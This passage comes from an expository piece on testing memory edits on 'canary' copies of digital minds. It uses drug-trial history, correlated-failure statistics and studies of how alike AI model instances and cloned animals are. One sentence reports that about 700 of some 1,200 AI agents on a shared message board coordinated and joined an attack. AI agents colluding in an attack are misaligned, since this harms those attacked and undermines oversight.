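Surveillance after approval did find a small excess. NEJM Journal Watch reports one to six additional cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix in several high- and middle-income countries. At that rate, we would expect between a third of an additional case and two additional cases among the vaccinated infants in the RotaTeq trial. The trial included 68,000 infants, more than four times as many as all the earlier trials together, but it was still too small to show the excess.

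Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, also emerged as a side effect of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine only after its release. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) reported on a trial in which about 21,700 people received the vaccine and as many received a placebo. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster et al., 2022) confirmed 1,626 reported cases among 192 million people who had received an mRNA vaccine. At that average rate, about 0.2 cases would be expected among the trial's vaccine recipients. The average hides a higher risk in young males. Among boys aged 16 and 17, the rate was about 106 per million second doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, or 1 in 9,400. Even a large trial can miss such a harm if few of its volunteers belong to the group at risk.

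Safety problems after approval are common. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or a safety announcement from the regulator. Only three were withdrawn. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Small samples explain only part of this, since some harms appear only after long use or in patients whom the trials left out. Operators therefore have reason to keep monitoring the main population for years after the canaries pass their tests, and to keep the means of reversing the edit.

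### When one volunteer is enough

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, and its developer hoped to use it against autoimmune disease. In its first human trial, in London on 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. All six men given the drug suffered a cytokine storm, a violent immune reaction, and were in intensive care by midnight. Their dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and monkeys had shown no signs of illness at 500 times that dose.

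The first man to receive the drug would have been enough to reveal the danger if the staff had waited to see how he reacted. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man Studies* (2007), the staff gave the injections at ten-minute intervals starting at 8:00, and the sixth man received the drug at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each injection, so by the time the first man could have shown any, all six had received the drug. The protocol required at least 14 days of observation between one group of eight and the next, but stated no interval between the men within a group.

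The remedy is sentinel dosing, in which staff give the drug to one person, or to a pair in which one receives a placebo, and treat nobody else until enough time has passed for a reaction to appear. Outsourcing-Pharma's *BIA 10-2474* (2016) notes that the European Medicines Agency has advised this for high-risk drugs since the TGN1412 trial. The working party wanted every first-in-human protocol to state and justify a "proper interval" between subjects, based on how fast the drug acts and how long the laboratory takes to return results. It also compared schedules for giving six people the drug and six a placebo. Treating them one at a time requires 11 waits, while treating them as six pairs requires only five but makes it easier to guess who received what.

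The trial had only eight subjects, yet it was more convincing than the RotaShield trials, which had 14,687. A standard significance test does not explain why. The two men who stayed well were the two who received the placebo, and there are 28 ways to choose two men from eight, so the p-value is 1/28, or about 0.036. The working party pointed out that people are certain because of the timing and because they know a placebo almost never causes a cytokine storm, not because of the p-value. For a harm with a background rate close to zero, a control group adds very little.

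The working party's report also gives an example of when a sentinel is useful. Two researchers, Smith and Jones, both put the risk to the first volunteer at about 0.9%. Jones is certain that every volunteer independently faces a risk of exactly 0.9%. Smith is 99% sure that the risk is 0.1%, but allows a 1% chance that the drug harms 80% of those who take it. If the first volunteer reacts, Jones still puts the risk to the second at 0.9%, while Smith raises it to 71%.

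Suppose six people will receive the drug. If all six take it together, Smith and Jones both expect an average of 0.054 people to be harmed. If one person goes first as a sentinel and the other five follow only if that person stays well, Smith's figure falls to about 0.022, while Jones's falls only from 0.0540 to 0.0536. A sentinel therefore greatly reduces expected harm when the uncertainty is about whether the drug is dangerous to nearly everyone, but hardly reduces it when the reaction is scattered.

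### Early groups on a different schedule

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, showed that a lack of harm in early groups can reveal little about safety once the treatment changes. The drug, BIA 10-2474, was meant to treat conditions such as pain by blocking an enzyme called FAAH. Bird, Bailey and colleagues compared the approved plan with what happened in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*. Eight groups took single doses, rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Other groups then took the drug once a day for ten days, the fourth at 20 mg and the fifth at 50 mg. Each group had eight members, six of whom received the drug.

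On the fifth day at 50 mg, one man developed blurred vision and a severe headache. He was in hospital by the evening, in a coma the next morning, and died a week later. The other five on the drug received a sixth dose the morning after he fell ill. All five also went to hospital, the last as a precaution.

By then 48 people had taken a single dose and 24 had taken repeated doses of up to 20 mg. If we treated these 72 as one clean sample, the zero-event bound would be 4%. In the next group, most of those who took the drug, at 50 mg a day, fell ill. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to the schedules that the 72 people had followed.

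The drug probably built up gradually in the brain, as the French experts thought (Medical Xpress, 2016). This would explain why it did harm on the fifth day at 50 mg but not after a single dose of 100 mg. If the body removes half of the drug each day, the amount present just after each daily dose is 50 mg, 75 mg, 87.5 mg and so on, and never exceeds the 100 mg that volunteers had already taken at once. If removing half takes two days, the amount passes 100 mg after the third dose and reaches 140 mg after the fifth. Bird and colleagues argue that the 50 mg schedule would have been hard to justify unless the drug left the body about as fast as in the first case. But the French investigators had found that it left slowly, and more slowly at higher doses.

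An operator could make the same mistake with edits. Suppose each of five memory edits has passed its own trial with 3,000 fresh canaries, and the main population then receives all five in five weeks. A copy might cope with one gap in its past but begin to doubt everything when it finds several. No copy in the five trials had more than one gap, so pooling the results from all 15,000 canaries would not reveal this problem.

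The early groups in Rennes may also have shown signs of harm. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day had disturbed vision, which the safety committee judged unrelated to the drug. The rules for stopping were also very lax. The plan's guideline was to stop raising the dose if four or more people in a group had the same severe reaction to the drug. With six people on the drug, a reaction that affects half of all users would reach that threshold only 34% of the time. For abnormal laboratory results and certain other signs, the threshold was all six people.

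Sentinel dosing might have helped if the staff had used it differently. They treated one pair a day ahead of the others only in the group with the lowest single dose. If they had done the same in the 50 mg group, the pair would still have looked healthy when the others began, but the others would have had four doses instead of six when the sentinel fell ill on day five. Having a pair complete the full ten days first would have protected the others entirely. Bird and colleagues add that one pair is not enough if volunteers vary greatly in susceptibility, and that some groups may need several pairs at intervals of a day or longer.

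### What changes when the subjects are copies

That last recommendation rests on a difference between people and copies. Humans differ in their genes, age, health and history, so a drug may harm 1 person in 10,000 because only 1 in 10,000 has a constitution that makes them vulnerable to it. Large trials are partly meant to find such people. Fresh copies of one template all have the same constitution, much as inbred laboratory animals share nearly all their genes. The first canary therefore tests that constitution for all of them, and testing the other 2,999 does not help find rare ones.

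This makes a sentinel more valuable for copies than for people, and a bare count of canaries less informative. It also limits how far the result applies. The boys with myocarditis belonged to a group whose risk the average hid, and a second template could be such a group by itself. If the billion copies came from a thousand templates, 3,000 canaries from one template could all stay well while every copy of another broke down. If someone waited for the results, one canary from each template would be a better first test.

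Control groups are far easier to get for copies than for drug trials. A drug company has to recruit every person who takes a placebo, but the unedited main population of copies is already at work, and its breakdowns can be counted. With a billion controls, the background rate is known almost exactly, so detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 120,000 canaries instead of two groups of 235,000 each.

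The controls must still live through the same period as the canaries. The Royal Statistical Society's working party describes a trial of a drug's effect on breathing in which the physicians were sure that the date of treatment would not matter. The trial started late and ran into the hay fever season, so the analysis had to allow for the date. Similarly, if a canary trial coincides with a stressful month at work and the operator compares it with last year's breakdowns, the operator could confuse the effect of the month with the effect being tested.

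Copies also allow a comparison that is impossible with people. If an edited canary breaks down, the operator can restore its state from just before the edit and run it again without the edit, using the same inputs and random numbers. If it breaks down again, the edit was not needed to cause the breakdown. Only the canaries that break down need a second run. The operator no longer needs a larger sample to average out background breakdowns, so the required number returns to about 16,000 for 80% power. With RotaShield, this comparison would have shown which of the five infants fell ill because of a vaccine.

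The second run is an exact control only while the inputs stay the same. An edited copy that no longer remembers its sister's death may call her number, which the unedited copy will not do. The two runs then contain different conversations, and a breakdown a month later could come from one of these rather than directly from the missing memory. The operator would then have to repeat both runs many times with different random numbers and compare how often each version breaks down, and each repetition may put another mind through the breakdown.

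## Does exposing more copies of the same mind add information?

Most of the calculations so far assume that canaries react independently. But copies of one mind in the same situation may all react or all stay well, in which case a very large trial can provide very little information.

Two memory edits can each cause a breakdown in 1 exposure in 10,000 on average, but in different ways. With the first edit, breakdowns are scattered because every copy runs the same small risk in every situation. With the second, breakdowns are shared because one situation in 10,000 contains something that breaks every edited copy, such as a photograph of the dead sister, and the rest are harmless.

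| | Scattered breakdowns | Shared breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single canary breaks down | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance that 10,000 canaries in one situation show the problem | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance that 10,000 canaries in 10,000 unrelated situations show it | 63% | 63% |
| Breakdowns among a billion copies that all meet the same situation | about 100,000 | almost always none, but a billion if the condition holds |

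Adding canaries in one situation helps only if the breakdowns are scattered. The expected number of breakdowns in the main population is 100,000 for both edits. The actual number will almost certainly be within 1% of that if the breakdowns are scattered, but if they are shared, it depends on how much the copies' situations have in common. AI systems already have a great deal in common because a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it.

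### When the risk depends on the situation

Software engineers studied this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the majority decides the output. If the programs failed independently, a few ordinary ones could together be extremely reliable. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that engineers should not expect independent failures, even from teams that never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others and many teams get the hard ones wrong.

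The model carries over to copied minds. Let θ(x) be the probability that a copy reacts in situation x. Situations arise at random, and the average of θ over all of them is the overall reaction rate p. Two copies in situation x both react with probability θ(x)², so across all situations the probability that both react is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much the risk θ differs between situations. If the copies were independent, both would react with probability p², so the variance is the extra probability that both react. It is zero only if practically every situation carries the same risk.

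Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins. The extra percentage point arises because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither affects the other.

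The correlation ρ between two copies in the same situation is the variance divided by p(1 − p), the largest value the variance can have. It ranges from 0 for independent copies to 1 for copies that always do the same thing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes making AI agents more reliable by having them vote, uses the same quantity, written as (P(both fail) − p²)/(p(1 − p)).

If the copies are identical and their software has no randomness, either all of them react in a given situation or none does, so θ can only be 0 or 1. Then θ² equals θ, so ρ is 1 and two copies react together with probability p instead of p². For the edits in the table, that is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 million. Random numbers in the simulation or differences that build up as copies live apart would bring ρ below 1.

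Even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of the programs to fail. An average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, that reliability requires seventeen programs. The correlation between two of these programs' failures is only about 0.03, yet they fail together about 145 times as often as independent programs would.

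The model assumes that copies in the same situation do not influence each other. If one frightened copy convinces its colleagues that their employer has tampered with their memories, one unlucky reaction can become hundreds. An operator should count such a group as one observation, however many of its members break down.

### What a group of similar canaries is worth

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples whose members resemble each other, such as several people from one household. Suppose that m canaries share a situation and the operator records whether each one reacts, a result with variance σ². If the canaries were independent, their average would have variance σ²/m. When they are correlated, each pair also adds a covariance of ρσ², and including all the pairs gives

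variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a concept from the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of canaries by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent canaries that would estimate the reaction rate equally well. The table applies this to 10,000 canaries, with 100 copies in each of 100 situations. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a reaction with an average rate of 1 in 10,000.

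| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Detection, using the effective sample size | Detection, using the beta-binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | about 1,680 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | about 198 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in practice, but it cuts the effective sample size by five sixths. Adding copies to the same situations cannot make up the loss, because the copies in one situation never provide more information than 1/ρ independent canaries, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 20 canaries when ρ is 0.05 and two when it is 0.5.

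The effective sample size describes how precisely the operator can estimate a rate. For the chance of seeing at least one reaction it is only an approximation, because that chance depends on the whole distribution of θ. A common choice is the beta distribution, with parameters α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The number of reactions in each situation then follows a beta-binomial distribution. With k situations and m copies in each, the exact detection probability is

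1 − [B(α, β + m)/B(α, β)]^k,

where B is the beta function. The formula is easier to follow one canary at a time. If i canaries in a situation have already stayed well, the chance that the next one reacts is

p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + iρ).

Suppose no earlier canary in a situation has revealed the problem. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the next one will is p for the first canary, p/2 for the second, p/3 for the third and p/100 for the hundredth. These small contributions add up, so the beta-binomial column shows more power than the approximation.

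The beta-binomial formula is exact only if θ has a beta distribution. Suppose instead that in half of all situations each copy reacts independently with probability p, and in the other half all copies react together with probability p. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 and the correlation is still 0.5, but the same 10,000 canaries now detect the edit 40% of the time instead of 5%. This is because about 5,000 of them face situations where copies react independently, which gives the trial a fair chance of finding a reaction. An operator therefore can't calculate the trial's power from p and ρ alone, which supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

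*The Six Sigma Agent* uses the same mixture of shared and independent failures for its voting agents, but its conclusion is too optimistic. It puts the correlation that eleven agents can tolerate at about 0.99, if each is wrong 5% of the time and the group may be wrong only 3.4 times in a million. But at that correlation the agents are all right or all wrong together in 99% of cases, and they are all wrong in 5% of those, so the vote would fail almost as often as a single agent. A simple majority vote would miss the target even with no correlation, because six or more of eleven independent agents would be wrong about 5.8 times in a million.

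Correlation also weakens the zero-event bound. If 10,000 canaries in 100 situations all stay well and the copies in each situation always react alike, the trial contains 100 observations. The upper bound on the share of dangerous situations is then about 3%, instead of 3 in 10,000. If all 3,000 canaries in the running example work in one office, the trial contains only one observation and the bound is 95%. The edit could break every copy in 19 out of 20 offices, and a trial in a single office would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

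### How many copies to put in each situation

Situations cost money. A new office, with its own tasks and colleagues, may cost far more than another copy in an office that already exists. Suppose that each situation costs C and each copy in it costs c. With k situations and m copies in each, the total cost is k(C + mc), and the variance of the estimated reaction rate is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/k. Multiplying the two cancels k, and the result is smallest when

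m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a situation costs as much as 100 copies and the correlation is 0.5, it is best to use ten copies per situation. A budget of 110,000 times the cost of a copy then covers 1,000 situations with ten copies each, which are worth about 1,800 independent canaries. The same budget would cover 100 situations with a thousand copies each. That trial exposes ten times as many copies, which puts more of them at risk if exposure can harm them, but it is worth only about 200 independent canaries.

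The best number of copies per situation rises to about 44 at a correlation of 0.05 and falls to about three at 0.9. The rule is for estimating a rate. For detecting a rare reaction under the beta-binomial formula, the best number in the example is about 32 instead of ten, but the change improves the chance of detection by only about 15%.

Researchers who test AI systems face a similar choice between asking more questions and repeating the same ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each. The paper considers only the number of runs, so it counts a new question the same as a repeat, and by its formula, adding questions is always better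 until none are left.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the choice directly. Their AI system searches the web and then answers a question from the documents it finds, and they wanted to measure the difference between two search strategies. They spent about 34 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, in each of three ways:

- With 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search, the standard error was 1.03 points.
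- With 298 questions, three searches and one answer, it was 1.18 points.
- With 174 questions, two searches and five answers, it was 1.54 points.

Asking more questions gave a standard error 33% lower than collecting more answers, and 12.6% lower than running more searches. The advantage is less certain once the price of searches is included. The plan with the most questions needed 5,435 paid searches, compared with 2,128 for the plan with repeated answers, and Ning and colleagues could not tell which of the two gave better value at any search price. The formula accounts for this through C/c, since repeating an old situation becomes more attractive when a new one is expensive.

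Removing most of the randomness from the answers hardly changed the precision of the comparison, because most of the uncertainty came from elsewhere. At the most deterministic setting, repeated answers to the same question from the same documents disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%.

One good reason to repeat some situations is to estimate ρ. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs always agree within a task, one run per task gives the exact score and the other four add nothing. But an evaluator who runs each task only once cannot discover whether the runs agree. Similarly, an operator with one canary in each situation gets the most information from each copy but cannot estimate ρ. Putting two or more copies in a small share of the situations would make an estimate possible, but only for reactions that occur.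 If every canary stays well, the operator learns nothing about the correlation of the catastrophic reaction. The operator would have to measure ρ for something milder and more common, such as signs of distress, and assume that ρ is similar for the catastrophic reaction.

### How alike are instances of one AI model?

Instances of one AI model usually generate text with some randomness, so two of them can answer the same question differently. Several research groups have measured how much those answers still have in common.

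Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made the largest of these measurements, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 freely available models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, thirty instances provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty instances reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the true value, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

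Once Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for the average error on each question, the remaining errors of instances in the same team and run were practically uncorrelated, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. The instances' answers varied independently around a shared wrong answer. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement after a debate did not indicate a better answer.

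Mustahsan and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation for AI agents that carry out longer tasks, running most agents 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent has to find and combine information from several documents. The lowest value, 0.304, came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly. The newer GPT-5 answered 44.2% of them correctly, with a correlation of 0.629. In this comparison, the more capable model was also more consistent, so repeated runs of it provided less new information.

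In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a model extract information from the same invented document many times, then combined the readings as if they were independent. The model's reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. With one reading, the resulting range of plausible values contained the truth 94% of the time. With 32 readings, the range was much narrower and contained the truth only 26% of the time. The overconfidence disappeared when the readings came from 16 independent documents.

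Bara also proves that, in general, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether they repeat one piece of evidence or confirm it independently. Likewise, a list of 10,000 clean canary results looks the same whether the copies worked in one office or in 10,000, which is another reason to record each canary's situation.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five different models judging the same software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent judges.

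The last column of this table applies Kish's formula to the measured correlations.

| Measurement | Correlation | Number of runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Different models estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 30 | 1.7 |
| One agent on GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.304 to 0.774 | 64 | 3.2 to 1.3 |
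| One agent on FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.50 to 0.71 | 64 | 2.0 to 1.4 |
| One model reading a document (Bara) | 0.719 | 32 | 1.4 |

All of these figures measure the correlation of common errors, not of a rare catastrophic reaction. They also depend on the choice of questions. A test that mixes trivial questions with impossible ones will produce a high correlation, since every run passes the trivial ones and fails the impossible ones. So 0.9 and 0.7 are not reliable values of ρ for an edit to a mind. The measurements do show that randomness in the output does not make instances independent.

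Research on open-ended requests, which have no correct answer, is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) gave 100 such requests to each of 25 models and collected 50 answers per request. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Similarity stayed high under a sampling method designed to increase variety, with 61% of pairs still above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, though the paper includes this comparison only to show how the scale works.

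*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. It found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it does, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither group collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the models are unusually repetitive.

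For canaries, rare answers matter more than the average similarity of answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Another 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers, many of them alongside other metaphors. A catastrophic reaction could be similarly rare, and a high average similarity would not rule it out.

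Instances can also become more alike by talking to each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents tend to conform when they interact, which makes their answers correlated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on a shared message board joined one attack. They had coordinated the attack on the board, so that share is not a clean estimate of correlation. An operator who wants to measure how alike copies are should keep some canaries apart and let others interact to find out whether reactions spread.

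### The dispute over inbred rats

Toxicologists have long debated how much variety a test population needs. They can test a chemical on an inbred strain, whose members are almost genetically identical, or on an outbred stock, whose members differ. NC3Rs, a British organisation for reducing and replacing animal experiments, includes in its references on the subject a paper by the geneticist Michael Festing, *Inbred strains should replace outbred stocks in toxicology, safety testing, and drug development* (2010).

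Festing proposes that toxicologists use small numbers of animals from several strains instead of relying on one strain. For example, they could replace a group of ten outbred rats with two rats from each of five strains that are as different from one another as possible. Animals within a strain vary little, so the chemical's effect is easier to detect. If the strains respond differently, the toxicologist also learns that genes affect the response, which is hard to see when every animal is genetically different.

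Testing a single strain can miss a hazard, however many animals are used. The National Research Council's *Rat Genetics and Toxicology* (2000) describes a dose of a carcinogen that gave mammary tumours to every rat of one strain and to none of another. A laboratory that kept only the resistant strain would have found the dose harmless. Using outbred stocks does not remove this danger. Some colonies of one outbred stock carried a mutation that made them about 1,000 times less sensitive to the acute effects of the poison TCDD than another outbred stock.

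Others see more value in mixed populations. A drug developer who answered a reader's question in UConn Health's *Inbred Versus Outbred Strains* reports that interest in outbred animals often grows as a drug moves from early research to toxicology. The Jackson Laboratory, which breeds and sells laboratory mice, regards inbred strains as vital where researchers need exact standardisation, but sees growing interest in diverse strains and outbred populations. It argues that nobody would want to test a drug on only a few people.

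The better design depends on how obvious the reaction is. Suppose a drug kills one genetic type in five, and a toxicologist tests it on ten animals. Ten animals of one strain will reveal the danger 20% of the time, two animals from each of five strains 67% of the time, and ten outbred animals, each with its own genetic type, 89% of the time. For a reaction this obvious, outbred animals are best. But if the drug only slightly raises a liver enzyme, natural differences among outbred animals can hide the effect. If genes account for three quarters of the variation, a comparison using animals of one strain needs only about a quarter as many animals.

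Catastrophic reactions are mostly of the obvious kind, so canary trials should favour variety. If there is only one template, that variety has to come from the situations the copies face. A rat strain stands in for humans, who have different genes, but these canaries share their template with the whole main population, so the usual objection to using a single strain doesn't apply. Festing's design then corresponds to putting a few copies in each of many different situations.

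Cloning also makes widespread failures very easy to find. If an edit breaks every copy in ordinary conditions, the first canary will show it, whereas a first human volunteer may happen to be resistant. If it breaks copies in only half of all ordinary situations, five canaries in five unrelated situations still have a 97% chance of revealing it. Unlike a healthy human volunteer, a canary that stays well in a situation can also show that every other copy would stay well in exactly that situation, at least until their experiences make them different. This holds if the copies are identical and their software has no random element.

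## How quickly do copies stop being alike?

Two fresh copies stay identical only while they receive the same inputs and their software contains nothing random. Working copies would probably diverge within seconds. But two copies can use different words, or make different decisions on a given day, and still react to a memory edit the same way. A canary trial depends on how fast copies diverge in their reactions, and that divergence may be much slower.

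### Where the differences come from

Different inputs are the most obvious source of divergence between copies, and the only one the operator wants. A billion copies that all read the same messages and did the same task would accomplish no more than one.

Randomness also makes copies diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of an AI agent on the same task typically diverge within the first tokens. The difference lasts because the model chooses each token based on everything it has already written.

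Even without random numbers, rounding in hardware can make copies diverge. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Copies that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results.

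Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much such rounding can change a model's answers. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. The company asked one model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the model set to choose the most probable token every time. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. These counts imply that 1.6% of pairs of answers differed at the 103rd token and at least 92% differed by the end.

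When Thinking Machines changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. An operator could remove this source of divergence by accepting slower processing, but would also have to keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect a model's responses.

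Learning can make a small early difference grow. A copy that happens to do well in its first negotiation may get more negotiations, improve with practice, and end up in a different career from a copy that did badly in its first. Other influences make copies more alike again, such as a shared training course or a manager who corrects unusual habits.

A simple model shows how much depends on which influence is stronger. Suppose that each day multiplies a copy's existing deviation from the average by a factor a, then adds a random deviation with variance v. After t days, the variance among copies is

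v(1 − a^(2t))/(1 − a²),

or vt if a is exactly 1. The table gives the standard deviation among copies as a multiple of the standard deviation after one day.

| Daily factor a | After 10 days | After 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (differences fade) | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 (differences persist) | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 (differences grow) | 5.2 | 256 |

After ten days the three populations are still fairly similar, so a short trial may not show which one the operator has. Growth at 1.1 could not continue forever in a real mind, but it could last long enough to make an early trial misleading.

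Copies that word their answers differently often reach the same judgement. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) had groups of about 50 identically instructed AI agents judge the sentiment of urban images. On average, 87% of a group gave its most common answer, and in half of the 1,200 groups at least 98% did. The researchers had set the randomness very low, so this agreement is close to the best case. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. By the second step, the runs had taken different actions in 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model but only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. How quickly copies diverge therefore depends on the mind as well as on its surroundings.

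### What mice, fish and twins show

No one can observe copied minds, but biologists have studied genetically identical animals. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical female mice in an enriched enclosure for three months and another 40 in standard cages. The enriched environment made the mice differ more from one another in some traits but not all. So sharing an enclosure does not keep animals alike if each can use it differently.

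Such differences can grow with time. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* tracked 38 female mice for 12 weeks in an enriched enclosure and measured how widely they roamed each night. Differences between individuals accounted for more of the variance as the weeks passed, because some mice kept exploring while others roamed less over time. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* found the same gradual divergence among genetically identical mice in a large shared habitat, including in how much time each spent alone.

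*What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* describes another experiment, in which all the mice had the same genes and outer environment. Differences in roaming explained 20% of the variation in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The other 80% had some other source, and the experiment does not establish that the new neurons caused the differences in behaviour.

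An experiment on clonal fish suggests that differences can arise even earlier. The Amazon molly is an all-female species whose offspring are genetically identical to one another. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, separated mollies at birth and raised them in highly standardised tanks. The fish still differed substantially in behaviour, although the researchers had expected these conditions to reduce individuality. Other mollies that were given more social contact did not differ from one another any more than these did.

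*Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* reports that clonal mollies already show lasting differences in activity on their first day of life. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* concludes that individuality may begin with processes before birth, although behaviour can still change later. A newer experiment, *Born This Way*, recorded 107 mollies every second for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, with some exposed to signs of a predator. It also traces individuality to before birth and finds that stress does little to alter it.

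Fresh software copies would not have this early source of difference, because they start with the same finished brain. Two mollies share a genome but grow separate brains, and small accidents of growth can make those brains differ. The fish are therefore weak evidence of how alike copies are at the start. The mice are more relevant to what happens afterwards, when each copy begins to choose its own experiences.

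Human twins provide evidence about how often two similar minds both break down. The probandwise concordance of a disorder is the chance that one twin has it if the other does. *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* reports that the concordance for schizophrenia is 33% in identical twins and 7% in fraternal twins. *Genetic and environmental factors of schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* notes that researchers have calculated concordance in two ways, which matters when comparing studies. If we count pairs instead of individual twins, the same 33% means that both twins have schizophrenia in only about a fifth of the pairs where at least one does.

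The concordance can be converted into the correlation ρ from the previous section. If a share p of the population develops the disorder and the concordance is c, then

ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p).

If about 1% of people have schizophrenia, the correlation between identical twins is about 0.32. Even a very large group of identical siblings with that correlation would provide no more information about the rate of schizophrenia than about three unrelated people.

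Even twins with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms. *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* reports concordances between 19.1% and 44.1% for different groups of symptoms in an analysis limited to schizophrenia. An operator who expects every copy to break down as the first canary did could therefore miss breakdowns in other copies.

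Twins are a poor stand-in for fresh copies because they share genes but not memories. An edit that removes the memory of a sister's death would remove a different memory from each twin. Two fresh copies would have the same memories of the funeral, the same feelings about it and the same habits for dealing with grief, so their concordance in the same situation could be close to 100%.
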